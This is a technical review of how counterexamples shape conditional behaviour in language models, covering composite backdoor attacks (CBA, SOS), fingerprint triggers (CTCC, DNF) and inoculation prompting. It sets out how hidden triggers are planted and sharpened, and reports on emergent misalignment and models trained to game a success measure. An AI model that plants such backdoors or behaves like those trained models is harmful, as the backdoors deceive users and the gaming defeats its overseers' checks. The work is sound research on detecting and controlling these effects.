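Matched examples can also make a model worse. In *Counterfactually-Augmented SNLI Training Data Does Not Yield Better Generalization Than Unaugmented Data*, Huang, Liu and Bowman (2020) compared RoBERTa trained on the 8,300 original and revised pairs from the 2019 study with RoBERTa trained on 8,300 ordinary SNLI pairs. The counterfactual data gave no advantage on MultiNLI, whose sentences come from other sources.

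One test adds the phrase "and false is not true" to every hypothesis, which introduces a negation without changing the correct label. On this test, models trained on the counterfactual data did worse than models trained on the 1,700 original pairs that the workers had started from. Huang and colleagues suspected that the edits had strengthened the association between negation and contradiction. The edited data were also less varied, with about 42,500 distinct four-word sequences compared with 60,200 in the same number of ordinary examples.

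*An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data* (Joshi and He, 2021) explains how this can happen, using a linear model close to the logistic one above. Suppose two features determine a label, and the editors change only one of them to flip it. The other feature keeps its value while the label changes, so it appears equally often with both labels. It cancels just as an accidental feature would, and the model learns to ignore it.

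Joshi and He proved that incomplete editing can be worse than none. In a simplified case where the genuine and accidental features are equally strong overall, this happens if the edited features account for less than about 77% of the genuine signal (measured by squared strength). In one of their examples, a caption describes two children eating pizza, and an editor creates a contradiction by changing "eating" to "drinking". A model trained on such edits may then miss the contradiction in a hypothesis with "three children", because the edits never changed the number.

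The same pattern appeared in real data. RoBERTa trained on edits that only inserted words scored 79.3% on new insertions, compared with 74.9% for a model trained on the same number of ordinary examples. On edits that changed a negation, it scored 55.0% and the other model scored 69.3%. Including more types of edit without enlarging the 1,400-example training set raised accuracy on MultiNLI. Larger sets weren't always more varied. With the full range of edits and more data, RoBERTa scored 70.0% on MultiNLI, still below the 73.8% it reached with ordinary SNLI examples.

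Some of this damage is tolerable in a fingerprint, because the owner chooses the trigger dialogues and can stick to the kinds of contradiction the model has learned. The owner can still prove ownership if the model recognises the contradiction in "I don't like water" followed by "I drank three bottles" but misses the one in "I live alone" followed by "my flatmate cooked dinner". However, if a thief discovered some of the triggers, the owner would have fewer kinds of contradiction to use in new ones.

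The effect on negation is more worrying because it concerns false activation. Joshi and He found that hypotheses with a negation were even more likely to be contradictions in the edited data than in the original data. If the contradicting messages in a fingerprint set had a similar bias, suppression examples could strengthen the negation cue that causes false activation. Using the same history in both dialogues would not prevent this, because the bias would be entirely in the final messages.

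### Checking for a shortcut in the final message

An owner can check the data for shortcuts before looking at the fingerprinted model. The *CTCC* training set has enough final messages to train a small classifier on them alone, without the dialogue history. The test set has 47 unseen trigger dialogues and 50 unseen suppression dialogues. Guessing would get about half of these 97 right and would exceed 60% only about one time in fifty. A clearly higher score would mean that the final message alone helps distinguish the two kinds of dialogue, although it wouldn't show that the fingerprinted model uses this shortcut.

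Testing the model itself requires changing the history. *Don't Learn, Ground* (2025) ran an equivalent test for natural language inference by giving RoBERTa uninformative premises. A model that relied on the premise should be about equally accurate on hypotheses that give their label away and on those that don't, but RoBERTa's accuracy on the two groups differed by 23.3 percentage points. The corresponding fingerprint test would put each contradicting message after an unrelated history and count how often *T* still appears.

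A stricter test pairs the same message with a history consistent with it, as in the third coffee row. *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets* (Gardner, Basmova and colleagues, 2020) proposed a method based on the same idea, but for testing instead of training. Experts build a contrast set by making small changes to a test example, usually so that the correct answer changes. A model passes the set only if it gets the original and every variation right, and its consistency is the share of sets it passes.

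Gardner and colleagues built contrast sets for ten datasets and tested a strong model of the time on each. On DROP, a reading test that requires arithmetic, the score fell from 79.9 on the original test to 54.2 on the altered examples, and consistency was 39.0%. On film reviews, the score fell less, from 93.8% to 84.2%, and consistency was 77.8%. People scored about 94% on both versions of the reviews, so the edits had not simply made them harder to judge.

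The measure suits a fingerprint well. A model that reads only the final message passes every matched pair like the first two coffee rows, but it gets only two of the four rows right, so it fails the full set. Gardner and colleagues warn, however, that contrast sets can show that a model has learned a wrong rule but not that it has learned the right one, because no set includes every relevant variation. The coffee set has this limitation too, since a model that activates whenever exactly one message contains "never" would get all four rows right.

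## Which incomplete triggers need their own counterexamples

No set of counterexamples covers every variation on a trigger, so an owner must choose which to write. This choice is easiest to analyse when the trigger has separate parts, such as two words that must both appear. The near-trigger inputs then form a finite list, and experiments show which of them a model handles correctly without being trained on them.

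### Counting the cases

A trigger with *n* parts has $2^n - 2$ incomplete triggers, which are all the subsets of its parts except the full set and the empty one. A trigger with parts A and B has two, A alone and B alone. Adding a third part, C, makes six: A, B, C, AB, AC and BC. A trigger with ten parts has 1,022.

Huang, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Composite Backdoor Attacks Against Large Language Models*, give this formula for a trigger whose parts, which they call keys, each belong in a particular component of the prompt. It covers everything only if a key can't turn up in the wrong component. A patch of colour in an image can't wander into a text instruction, but a word can appear anywhere in a text. If each of *n* keys may be absent or in any one of *n* components, there are $(n+1)^n$ arrangements, of which

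$$(n+1)^n - 2$$

are neither empty nor correct. That makes 7 for two keys and 62 for three. In 26 of the 62, all three keys are present and at least one is in the wrong place. Repeated keys and different word orders within a component would add still more.

An owner doesn't need to write separate counterexamples for every arrangement, because counterexamples for some arrangements also keep the model inactive on others. If the owner did write a set for each, counterexamples would soon make up most of the training data.

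### Leaving out one word at a time

In *Rethinking Stealthiness of Backdoor Attack against NLP Models*, Yang, Lin and colleagues (2021) began with a backdoor that activated on fragments of its trigger. Following an earlier attack, they trained BERT to put a film review in a target class whenever it contained the sentence "I have watched this movie with my friends at a nearby cinema last weekend". The full sentence caused the model to put 96.0% of reviews from the other class in the target class. The fragment "I have watched this movie with my friends" had the same effect on 94.4%, and "I have watched this movie last weekend" on 92.7%. A model without the backdoor misclassified about 7% of the same reviews. Either fragment could easily occur in a real review.

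Their own method, SOS, picks a few words from the sentence, such as "friends", "cinema" and "weekend", and the backdoor is meant to activate only when a text contains all of them. For the trigger examples, the researchers inserted all three words into reviews from the non-target class and changed the label to the target. For the negative samples, they inserted each pair of words into 10% of the reviews in each class and kept the original labels.

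The negative samples have to come from both classes. Suppose the target class is "positive". If every review with only "friends" and "cinema" inserted comes from the negative class, the model can learn the pair as a second trigger that turns positive reviews negative. If they all come from the positive class, the model can learn to associate the pair with "positive", which is the false activation that the negative samples are meant to prevent. With equal numbers from each class, the pair alone carries no information about the label, and the model has to rely on the rest of the review.

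Suppression dialogues have a milder version of this problem because their targets are free text instead of one of two labels. If all the ordinary replies were short and apologetic, for example, the near-trigger input could become a trigger for short apologies. Making the replies as varied as the model's usual ones would avoid this.

The negative samples in SOS cover only three of the six incomplete triggers, since the researchers never inserted a trigger word by itself. A simple score shows why this can be enough. Suppose the model starts from a constant *b*, adds a weight for each trigger word present and activates if the total is positive. The trigger examples and negative samples then require

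$$b + w_1 + w_2 + w_3 > 0, \qquad b + w_1 + w_2 < 0,$$

and the same for the other two pairs. Subtracting the second inequality from the first gives $w_3 > 0$, and the other pairs show that $w_1$ and $w_2$ are positive too. Taking a word away from a pair therefore lowers a score that is already negative:

$$b + w_1 = (b + w_1 + w_2) - w_2 < 0.$$

The argument works for any number of words. A ten-word trigger would need 10 kinds of counterexample, not 1,022.

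A neural network doesn't have to add up its evidence like this. It could activate on one trigger word and on three but not on two, and little in the SOS training data would penalize that. BERT didn't do this in the tests. The researchers tried 25 fragments of the trigger sentence, five on each of five datasets, of which 13 contained one trigger word and 12 contained two. On average, BERT assigned 6.1% of texts with one-word fragments to the target class and 8.9% of texts with two-word fragments, even though only the two-word case had its own negative samples.

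The results were slightly less clean with four trigger words, where the negative samples contained three of the words and the model was not trained on pairs. On a dataset of tweets, the model assigned 13.7% of texts with the fragment "Here are my comments", which contains two of the four words, to the target class. The rate was 8.0% in the three-word version, where "here" was not a trigger word. SOS changes only the trigger words' embeddings, which gives the model less freedom to learn a complicated rule than LoRA would, so the results may be somewhat optimistic for fingerprints.

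SOS triggers are designed to work in any word order. Yang and colleagues wrote four sentences containing "friends", "cinema" and "weekend" in various orders, and each activated the backdoor on about 96% of reviews. An owner who wants order or position to matter has to train the model on other counterexamples.

### The right keys in the wrong place

In the Composite Backdoor Attack (CBA), the position of each trigger word matters. Huang and colleagues divided each prompt into an instruction, such as "Detect the sentiment of the sentence", and an input, the sentence itself. In one experiment, "instantly" had to appear in the instruction and "frankly" in the input. When both did, LLaMA-7B was meant to answer "joy" whatever emotion the sentence expressed.

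The researchers began with two kinds of counterexample, one for each key alone in its proper place. They found that these were not enough and added three more: both keys in the instruction, both in the input, and the two keys swapped. The table shows how often sentences with another emotion received the answer "joy". In all three versions, the complete trigger worked at least 99.9% of the time.

| Position of the keys | Trigger examples only | With single-key counterexamples | With the three further sets |
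|---|---|---|---|
| "instantly" in the instruction | 1.86% | 2.37% | 1.42% |
| "frankly" in the input | 99.96% | 2.61% | 1.66% |
| Both in the instruction | 95.22% | 44.25% | 1.42% |
| Both in the input | 100.00% | 22.62% | 1.74% |
| Swapped | 93.95% | 3.01% | 1.23% |
| "frankly" in the instruction | 93.83% | 3.04% | 1.42% |
| "instantly" in the input | 2.06% | 2.33% | 1.15% |

For comparison, a model without the backdoor wrongly answered "joy" in 2.2% to 3.0% of these cases.

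Throughout the first column of results, the model activated whenever "frankly" appeared anywhere, and "instantly" made almost no difference. Every trigger example contained both words, so the model needed to learn only one.

The single-key counterexamples fixed this, but the model still had a high rate of false activation when both keys were in the same component. Huang and colleagues conclude that the model is not very sensitive to the position of the keys. That is true of the model trained only on trigger examples, but it can't fully explain the results for the model trained with single-key counterexamples. If that model had only checked whether both keys were present, it would also have activated on swapped keys, which it did only 3% of the time.

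Two other rules fit better. The model may have given more weight to a key in its proper place, so two keys in the same component would score higher than two swapped ones. Or it may have learned word order. The instruction comes before the input, so "instantly" came before "frankly" in every trigger example. Swapping the keys always reverses that order, while putting both at random positions in one component reverses it only about half the time. That roughly matches the 44% for the instruction but is further from the 23% for the input. Huang and colleagues report only the totals. Breaking these down by word order would show which rule is closer.

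The argument for leaving out one part at a time does not cover these cases, because a misplaced key adds a feature as well as removing one. The single-key counterexamples establish that "instantly" in the instruction is not enough, but they don't show what "frankly" contributes when it is also in the instruction. The model can therefore give "frankly" some of the weight there that it has in the input.

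The three further sets, each as large as the trigger set, brought every arrangement down to the level of a model without a backdoor, including those in the last two rows of the table, which had no counterexamples of their own. The figures show that the sets with both keys in one component were needed. The swapped set was less clearly needed, since the rate for swapped keys was already about 3% without it. The researchers added it because swapped keys had activated the model so often when it was trained on trigger examples alone.

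For prompts with three components, Huang and colleagues suggest treating two as a unit, applying the two-key recipe inside it, and then applying the recipe again between the unit and the third component. They did not test such prompts, and they warn that preventing every false activation becomes hard with too many components.

The problem is smaller when one key is an image. In a second set of experiments, the trigger was the word "perhaps" in a question together with a red square in a picture. Neither can appear in the other's place, so $2^2 - 2 = 2$ kinds of counterexample cover all the incomplete triggers. The red square alone almost never activated the models, but the word alone did so more than 60% of the time for some models and amounts of training data. *BackdoorVLM* (2025), a benchmark of backdoors in models that read both text and images, uses the same two kinds of counterexample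 but matches them more closely. For every training sample with both triggers, it includes one copy with only the text trigger and one with only the image trigger, each with the original response.

### A style and a cue in four cells

*DNF* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), a newer fingerprint, applies the same idea to writing style. It combines an outer condition, such as a prompt written as program code or Shakespearean prose, with an inner cue. In the paper's example, the cue is a variable named `fp_D98904` in the code. The training data cover all four combinations of style and cue. In the table, the variable name comes from the paper and the rest is illustrative.

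| Prompt | Code style | Cue | Target |
|---|---|---|---|
| A function with a variable named `fp_D98904` | Yes | Yes | Fingerprint response |
| The same function with its original variable names | Yes | No | Ordinary reply |
| "Our supplier lists a part called `fp_D98904`. What could it be?" | No | Yes | Ordinary reply |
| "How long should I boil an egg?" | No | No | Ordinary reply |

The middle two rows are suppression examples, and together they include both incomplete triggers. The training sets for code and Shakespearean prose have 3,000 samples each. In each set, 2,000 samples are ordinary prompts with neither the style nor the cue, and the other 1,000 cover the remaining three combinations of style and cue.

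A renamed variable is a lexical trigger, although Xu and colleagues call the inner cue semantic. Renaming a variable throughout a program doesn't change what the program does, so the cue is only in the characters. If the owner uses a different name each time, the trigger may be a pattern such as the prefix "fp_", which is still lexical. Xu and colleagues describe the cue for Shakespearean prose as "constrained lexical substitutions", which is more accurate. The Shakespearean style is the less literal of the two conditions because many different texts can satisfy it.

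Because the cue is a string, the most informative near-triggers are other strings, such as `fp_D98905` or another odd variable name in otherwise identical code. If the cue were a meaning, the owner would need prompts with nearby meanings instead. The four cells don't require any near-trigger strings, so a model that activated on every unusual variable name in code could fit all four if the other variable names were ordinary.

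The cue also has to be able to occur without the style, because the four-cell design needs examples of each without the other. Xu and colleagues describe the relation between the two as "entailment", by which they mean that the style makes the cue look natural. If the cue logically entailed the style, the cell for the cue without the style would be empty, and if the style entailed the cue, the cell for the style without the cue would be empty.

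An owner can easily write a prompt with the cue but not the style when the style is Shakespearean prose, by putting the substituted word in a modern sentence. When the style is code, it depends on how the cue is defined. A *renamed variable* can't occur outside code, but the string `fp_D98904` can appear in any sentence, as in the third row. *DNF* describes how the researchers made complete triggers by inserting cues into style-only prompts, but not how they made the cue-only prompts.

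These prompts are meant to teach the model to require the style as well, even though few users will ever type such a string into an ordinary question. Without them, the model could activate on the variable name alone, just as LLaMA-7B activated on "frankly" alone. *DNF* doesn't report results for each cell, and its false activation rate comes from general instructions, few of which would contain the cue. The results therefore don't show whether the fingerprint depends on both conditions.

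### Contradictions between the wrong turns

A contradiction is harder to divide into parts because it exists only between two messages, so leaving one out does not give an owner the most useful counterexample. But in a longer dialogue, a complete contradiction can fall between the wrong messages. The three-turn version of *CTCC*, in which the third user message has to contradict the first, includes counterexamples for this case. It has three classes of suppression example, illustrated here with new wording.

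| Type of dialogue | First user message | Second user message | Third user message | Target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | I never drink coffee. | It's raining here. | I had two espressos today. | *T* |
| No contradiction | I never drink coffee. | It's raining here. | I have never had an espresso. | Ordinary reply |
| Second and third contradict | It's raining here. | I never drink coffee. | I had two espressos today. | Ordinary reply |
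| First and second contradict | I never drink coffee. | I had two espressos today. | It's raining here. | Ordinary reply |

Counterexamples with a contradiction between the second and third messages can also remove the final-message shortcut that the two-turn training data leave open, because they can end with the same message as a trigger dialogue, as in the table. *CTCC* doesn't say whether its three-turn data reuse messages like this. Even without exact reuse, both kinds of dialogue end with a contradicting message, so phrasing common to such messages would no longer predict *T* on its own.

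The three classes leave out one pattern. Three messages form three pairs, and each pair may or may not contain a contradiction, which makes eight patterns. In four of these, the first and third messages agree, so the fingerprint should stay inactive. *CTCC* covers the pattern with no contradiction, the one where only the first and second messages contradict each other, and the one where only the second and third do. The fourth pattern has both of these contradictions. It can occur quite naturally in conversation: a user says "I never drink coffee", then "I had two espressos today", and then "Sorry, I meant two teas. I've never had an espresso."

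Suppression in the other cases does not imply suppression in this one, because this untrained dialogue combines two near-triggers. In SOS, training on pairs also covered single words because single words contain less of the trigger. If each wrong-turn contradiction adds 0.6 to a score that starts at −1, either one leaves the score at −0.4, but both together raise it to 0.2 and activate the model. In CBA, inputs with keys in the same component caused a similar problem because they combined a correctly placed key with a misplaced one.

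Longer dialogues have many more patterns. Four user messages form six pairs and so have 64 patterns of contradiction. *CTCC* argues that accidental activation nevertheless becomes less likely as dialogues grow. If a stray contradiction is equally likely to fall between any two of *i* user messages, the chance that it falls between the chosen two is

$$p = \frac{2}{i(i-1)},$$

or 1/3 for three messages and 1/6 for four. This is the chance that a contradiction lands in the chosen place. It is also the chance of activation only if the model ignores contradictions everywhere else, which is what the wrong-turn counterexamples are meant to teach. The formula therefore says little about the two-turn fingerprint, whose training data lack them. For the three-turn version, *CTCC* gives no false activation rate, so it remains unknown whether the model learned which turns matter.

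### When position is the whole condition

Two papers from 2026 show that a position can be the entire trigger condition, although the CBA results could suggest that language models are poor at learning positions. Lu and colleagues tied a backdoor to the ninth reply and checked that it responded to the turn number rather than the length of the conversation. At the ninth reply, the special response appeared 97% to 99% of the time, whether the preceding text averaged about 1,800 tokens or 3,900. At the eighth reply, with about 3,800 tokens of preceding text, the backdoor stayed inactive in 99.84% of cases.

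*MetaBackdoor* (Wen, Russinovich and colleagues, 2026) found that input length alone can also be the trigger. In four open models, the planted behaviour appeared in 97% to 100% of inputs of the chosen length. Tests on one model showed that it was responding to the distances between tokens. The researchers changed the information the model receives about each token's position, but left the text unchanged. Adding the same number to every position had no effect on short inputs, but tripling the spacing between positions made the model treat all of them as long.

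These findings are compatible with the CBA results. A model has access to position, but training does not push it to use that information unless the examples require it. In CBA, the model learned from trigger examples alone to detect one word anywhere, and counterexamples with misplaced keys taught it to use position as well. Lu and colleagues saw something similar when they removed from one model's training both the ordinary replies for the other turns and a penalty on giving the special response there. The model then stayed inactive at only 5.6% of the turns where it should have, compared with almost all of them before.

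A length condition, unlike a set of keys, also has no natural list of incomplete versions. If the condition is 90 tokens or more, an input of 89 tokens is nearly a trigger and one of 85 is somewhat less so, with no obvious cutoff. Wen and colleagues found that activation rose gradually around the threshold. Adding counterexamples just outside the condition made the boundary sharper but also lowered activation on some valid triggers.

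Wen and colleagues also combined a length threshold with the string "cf", using all four combinations of the two conditions, as in DNF. The model tended to rely on "cf" and use the length too little, so they had to add more examples close to the threshold. Covering every combination is not always enough when one condition is much easier to learn than the other.

This means a fingerprinted model could learn turn number or length as a shortcut. A shared history rules out turn number, but not the length of the final message. DNF could have a larger problem if its code prompts are much longer than its ordinary ones, because the model could learn length instead of style. The owner could compare token counts across the sets before training and, if they differ, shorten or replace some examples.

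## How the number and variety of counterexamples change the result

Measuring how much suppression examples contribute requires training the same model several times and changing only those examples. *CTCC* reports no such comparison. Huang and colleagues came closest in 2023 with CBA, whose trigger needs one word in the instruction and another in the input. Newer evidence, mostly about variety, comes from a 2026 method for keeping unwanted habits in training data from becoming a model's default behaviour.

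### The number of counterexamples

Huang and colleagues varied the number of trigger examples, which they give as a percentage of the original training set, and a ratio they call α:

$$\alpha = \frac{\text{examples in each set of counterexamples}}{\text{trigger examples}}.$$

The experiments used five kinds of counterexample, so α = 1 means five counterexamples for every trigger example. (*CTCC* also has α = 1, but with only one kind.) The emotion dataset had 16,000 training sentences, so 3% means 480 trigger examples.

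With 480 trigger examples and α = 0.5, or 240 counterexamples of each kind, the open model GPT-J-6B gave the planted answer to 35.11% of sentences that had only the instruction word. With α = 1, the rate was 3.44%. Higher values of α brought no steady improvement, and adding counterexamples made the full trigger produce the planted answer slightly less often.

In a second comparison, the researchers kept α at 1 and raised the number of trigger examples from 160 to 480. Activation rose from 81.50% to 96.17%, and false activation on the instruction word alone fell from 32.94% to 3.44%. The number of counterexamples also tripled, so this comparison can't show which increase mattered. However, the α = 0.5 training set had three times as many trigger examples as the smallest set but only 50% more of each type of counterexample, and its false activation was no lower. The extra counterexamples therefore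 probably account for most of the drop in false activation. This conclusion is tentative because the researchers describe repeating each evaluation three times but don't describe repeating the training runs.

Models that read images gave similar results. When the share of trigger examples rose from 1% to 5% in a dataset of questions about images, LLaMA-7B's activation rate rose from 88.97% to 95.70%, and its false activation rate when only the text trigger word was present fell from 21.88% to 6.00%.

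### When the full trigger stops working

Counterexamples can also suppress the response to the full trigger. The table shows LLaMA-7B after training with no counterexamples, with the two sets that each contain a single trigger word, and with all five sets. Each cell gives the activation rate, then the false activation rate for sentences with only the input word, "frankly".

| Trigger examples | No counterexamples | Two sets | Five sets |
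|---|---|---|---|
| 160 (1%) | 99.9% / 99.7% | 39.6% / 26.7% | 28.1% / 16.7% |
| 480 (3%) | 100.0% / 100.0% | 100.0% / 6.2% | 100.0% / 1.7% |
| 800 (5%) | 89.7% / 86.1% | 99.9% / 2.9% | 98.3% / 0.4% |

With 160 trigger examples, the model easily learned to respond to "frankly", but it didn't learn the combination that made up the full trigger. Counterexamples then removed most of its response to both the single word and the full trigger. The resulting activation rate of 28.1% was not far above the 16.5% for a model without a backdoor. With 480 trigger examples, the same proportion of counterexamples didn't weaken the response to the full trigger.

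Activation sometimes fell as the training data grew. In BLOOM-7B, it dropped from 94.47% to 76.70% when trigger examples rose from 3% to 5%, while false activation rates fell from about 2% to about 1%. Huang and colleagues suggest that the model had overlearned the counterexamples and partly treated the trigger words as a sign never to give the planted answer. GPT-J-6B had a similar drop, from 96.17% to 84.67%. When trigger examples reached 10%, activation was above 99% in both models.

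Over-suppression of this kind is a good explanation for the first row of the table but a doubtful one for the drop at 5%. The proportion of counterexamples was the same at 3%, 5% and 10%. The last row shows that LLaMA-7B's activation also fell at 5% when its training included no counterexamples. With all five sets, five of the seven text models tested did at least slightly worse at 5% than at 3%. If the models shared the same 5% sample, something unusual about that sample could have caused the drop.

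The same doubt applies to the comparison of model sizes. LLaMA-7B reached 100% activation with 3% trigger examples. LLaMA-13B reached 89.9% at 3% and almost 100% at 5%. LLaMA-30B reached 96.5% at 3%, fell to 50.3% at 5% and reached 100% at 10%. Huang and colleagues conclude that larger models need more examples, but the evidence for this in the 30B model is largely the dip at 5%. At 1%, activation was lowest in the smallest model (28.1%, compared with 70.0% for the 13B model and 50.8% for the 30B model). Souly and colleagues found that the number of examples needed barely depended on model size, which also counts against a general rule, although their trigger was a single phrase.

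The word that caused more false activations also varied between models. At 1%, LLaMA-13B activated on 17.0% of sentences with only the instruction word and 4.8% of those with only the input word. For LLaMA-30B, the figures were 0.6% and 39.4%. An owner therefore can't test one incomplete trigger on one model and assume that the others are safe. The exact numbers of examples are now mostly of historical interest, since these models date from 2021 to 2023 and their triggers were fixed words.

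### The same prompt on every example

Inoculation prompting is a way of training on data in which a wanted and an unwanted trait occur together. Suppose a trainer has helpful answers in French, all written in capital letters, and wants a model to learn to answer in French but not in capitals. Discarding every example with capitals would leave no data, so the trainer puts the instruction "You write every response in ALL CAPS" before each example during fine-tuning and removes it afterwards. Because the instruction already accounts for the capitals, training puts less pressure on the model to write in capitals by default. *Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (Africa and Holmes, 2026) states that Anthropic has used this technique in training Claude Opus 4.6.

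The result resembles a backdoor, with the instruction as the trigger and the capitals as the special response. An unintended prompt can also activate it. *Inoculation Prompting* (2025) reports that in models trained this way on insecure code, the prompt "You write secure code" could still bring out emergent misalignment, which is harmful behaviour well outside the subject of the training data.

In *Don't Inoculate Everything*, an early post about their work, Dymkiewicz, Farrelly and colleagues attribute this leakage to a lack of contrast. If every example has the same prompt, the data contain no example of what the model should do under a different one. This also weakens the wanted trait, because the model has no example of it without the instruction. A trigger set without suppression examples likewise contains no example of how the model should respond when the trigger is absent.

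Their remedy is Stratified Inoculation Prompting (SIP), which the full paper, Dymkiewicz, Farrelly and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Inoculate Everything*, tests on six combinations of model and traits. The models have between 7 and 70 billion parameters. SIP needs a small set of clean examples, which have the wanted trait but not the unwanted one. The mixed examples, which have both, keep the inoculation prompt. The clean examples get prompts of four kinds:

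- neutral prompts, such as "Please act as a supportive assistant";
- unrelated statements, such as a fact about snow leopards;
- requests for the opposite behaviour, such as writing only in lower case;
- the inoculation prompt itself, with an order not to follow it.

In the standard version, about 250 clean examples appear five times each and fill a quarter of the roughly 5,000 training positions.

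The next table gives average leakage, the strength of the unwanted trait on a scale from 0 to 100 under prompts that don't request it. Training for the first three columns used the same examples, each once, and only the prompts on the clean examples differed. The last column shows the standard version of SIP, which repeats clean examples.

| Unwanted trait | Inoculation prompt on all | One neutral prompt on clean examples | Varied prompts on clean examples | Varied prompts and repetition |
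|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 50.8 | 31.3 | 29.8 | 25.3 |
| Capital letters | 31.4 | 28.9 | 9.8 | 5.2 |
| Poetic style | 19.8 | 29.8 | 24.4 | 14.1 |
| Dangerous sports advice | 61.7 | 50.8 | 41.8 | 31.6 |
| Harmful financial advice | 80.5 | 61.8 | 44.7 | 28.6 |
| Dangerous medical advice | 75.2 | 56.1 | 58.5 | 29.7 |
| Average | 53.2 | 43.1 | 34.8 | 22.4 |

The comparison isolates the effect of the prompts better than the CBA experiments isolate the effect of the counterexamples, and it includes three training runs per condition. On average, one contrasting prompt helped and varied prompts helped more. But varied prompts brought no clear gain over a single one for medical advice, and a single neutral prompt was worse than none for poetic style.

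Emergent misalignment was also lower with SIP. After training on harmful financial advice, 12.6% of coherent answers to unrelated questions were harmful with SIP, compared with 28.5% with ordinary inoculation prompting. *OPBACKDOOR* (Xue, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) also found that conditional activation was weaker when training lacked matched inactive cases.

### Which contrasts mattered

Dymkiewicz and colleagues tested which kinds of prompt reduced leakage by leaving out one kind at a time and giving its share to the others. Leaving out orders to disregard the inoculation prompt raised leakage by 2.0 points, and leaving out requests for the opposite behaviour raised it by 1.5 points. Leaving out neutral prompts or unrelated statements changed it by about half a point or less, which could be chance. The two kinds with the larger effects are closest to the trigger in wording or subject,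 as expected from the argument for suppression examples. But even these effects are small, probably because the remaining kinds overlap a lot with the one left out.

Repetition could replace many distinct clean examples. Filling a quarter of the training positions with repeated copies of the 250 examples gave slightly less leakage than filling them with 1,250 different ones. Increasing the share to half raised average leakage a little. These results may not apply to an owner who writes a few suppression dialogues and copies them exactly, because exact copies would add no new contrast. In SIP, the copies had different prompts, so the part of the input that carried the condition still varied.

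Labelling errors increased leakage mainly when they put the unwanted trait under prompts that didn't ask for it. Replacing 5% of the clean responses with mixed ones changed about 60 of the 5,000 training positions and raised average leakage from 22.4 to 29.7. Replacing 50% raised it to 58.9. The opposite error, pairing the inoculation prompt with clean responses, barely affected leakage even at 50%, but it weakened the trigger roughly in proportion to the number of responses replaced.

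In fingerprint training, the first error corresponds to putting a consistent dialogue in the trigger set, and the second to putting a contradictory one in the suppression set. If these errors have the same effects there, an owner who cares most about avoiding false activation should keep doubtful contradictions, such as the one about drinking water, out of the trigger set.

The choice of counterexamples also affects whether a model learns to respond to a prompt's exact wording or to its meaning. In an experiment in the earlier post, Dymkiewicz and colleagues added rephrased inoculation prompts to some of the clean examples. The models then showed much less of the unwanted trait under new requests for it, but their response to the exact prompt hardly changed. Standard SIP had a similar effect in the capital-letters case, where 90.6% of letters were capitals under the exact prompt and 14.0%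 under other requests for capitals. That precision would suit a lexical trigger, but it would be over-suppression for a semantic trigger, which the owner wants to work with new wordings of the same meaning.

### A password with one missing counterexample

An extension of SIP in the full paper made the unwanted trait depend on both the inoculation prompt and a password, the rare word "dziew". The mixed examples had both. The clean examples had various prompts, including the inoculation prompt, with either a wrong password or none.

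This left one of the two incomplete triggers without counterexamples, and the model often suppressed the behavior less reliably on that one. The score for dangerous medical advice was about 97 with both the inoculation prompt and the password. It was 31.7 with the inoculation prompt alone, which had counterexamples, and 55.3 with the password and a neutral prompt, which had none. For sycophancy, the corresponding scores were 75.1, 22.5 and 45.7. Poetic style followed the same pattern, but the gap was smaller or absent in the other three cases. The missing counterexamples are a likely cause, although Dymkiewicz and colleagues did not train a version that included them.

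### How far the SIP results extend

SIP reduced leakage but did not eliminate it. In the full paper, leakage was clearly higher than in a model trained only on clean examples in four of the six cases. For financial advice, it was 28.6 with SIP and 3.9 with clean examples alone. The earlier post, which covered five of the six cases, had reported that average leakage fell to the level of the model trained only on clean examples. The wanted trait was usually preserved better than under ordinary inoculation prompting, but the use of technical terms in financial answers fell from 87.9 to 80.1.

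Africa and Holmes tested SIP on newer models with 27 to 32 billion parameters. They also tried a version with a larger pool of 500 distinct clean examples, which filled half of the training positions. In one test, the training answers gamed a stated measure of success. The table shows how strongly the models did the same after training when not prompted to, on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Model | No inoculation | SIP | SIP with more clean examples |
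|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-27B | 78.4 | 16.9 | 15.5 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 80.7 | 17.7 | 15.4 |
| OLMo-3.1-32B | 44.2 | 31.3 | 22.2 |

Introducing any contrast produced most of the improvement, and additional clean examples helped substantially only in OLMo. Results for other traits were less favourable. When the training data contained harassment, OLMo's leakage was 8.8 without inoculation and 20.3 with SIP.

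Dymkiewicz and colleagues tested SIP on an earlier case of leakage, in a model trained on obvious lies, but the result was inconclusive. Ordinary inoculation prompting produced only 5 misaligned answers out of 742, so there was almost no leakage to reduce, and SIP produced 6 out of 731. Their tests also used a fixed list of prompts and did not search automatically for others that might bring the trait out.

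The numbers are hard to transfer between SIP and fingerprints because an inoculation prompt is an explicit request for the behaviour it triggers, so a model can connect the two before any fine-tuning. A contradiction about drinking water has no such connection to a fixed fingerprint response, so the model has to learn the link from the trigger examples while the suppression examples limit it. The CBA results suggest that too few trigger examples can then produce a fingerprint that hardly activates.

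## How false activation is measured and what a zero shows

*CTCC* reports a false activation rate of 0% on every set of inputs tested. The largest set had 5,000 prompts and the smallest had 100. The smallest set is more informative about suppression examples because its inputs resemble the trigger much more closely.

### Three tests for three claims

Near-trigger inputs, which machine-learning researchers often call hard negatives, test whether the model learned the intended condition. This test is the most directly relevant to suppression examples.

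Testing on ordinary inputs measures how often users will activate the fingerprint by accident. A model that has learned the trigger condition badly can still pass this test, because few ordinary inputs come close to the trigger. Published definitions don't always separate ordinary inputs from those that resemble the trigger. *Backdoor4Good* (2026), a benchmark of backdoors planted for useful purposes, defines unintended activation as the share of clean inputs that produce the triggered behaviour, where "clean" means only that the trigger is absent.

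Testing models that were never fingerprinted helps check the ownership claim by showing whether the special response is distinctive. It doesn't show whether suppression examples work, because those models never trained on any.

### CTCC's zeros

The main false activation test in *CTCC* used 100 suppression dialogues and 100 normal ones. Half of each came from the training set and half were new. None of the three fingerprinted models activated on any of the dialogues. The paper reports one pooled rate for both kinds of dialogue, but because that rate is zero, the rate for each kind must also be zero.

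The researchers also inspected the results of 200 natural multi-turn prompts by hand and ran 5,000 samples from Dolly, an open instruction dataset. Neither test produced a false activation. *CTCC* doesn't specify which of its fingerprinted models it used in these tests or where the 200 prompts came from.

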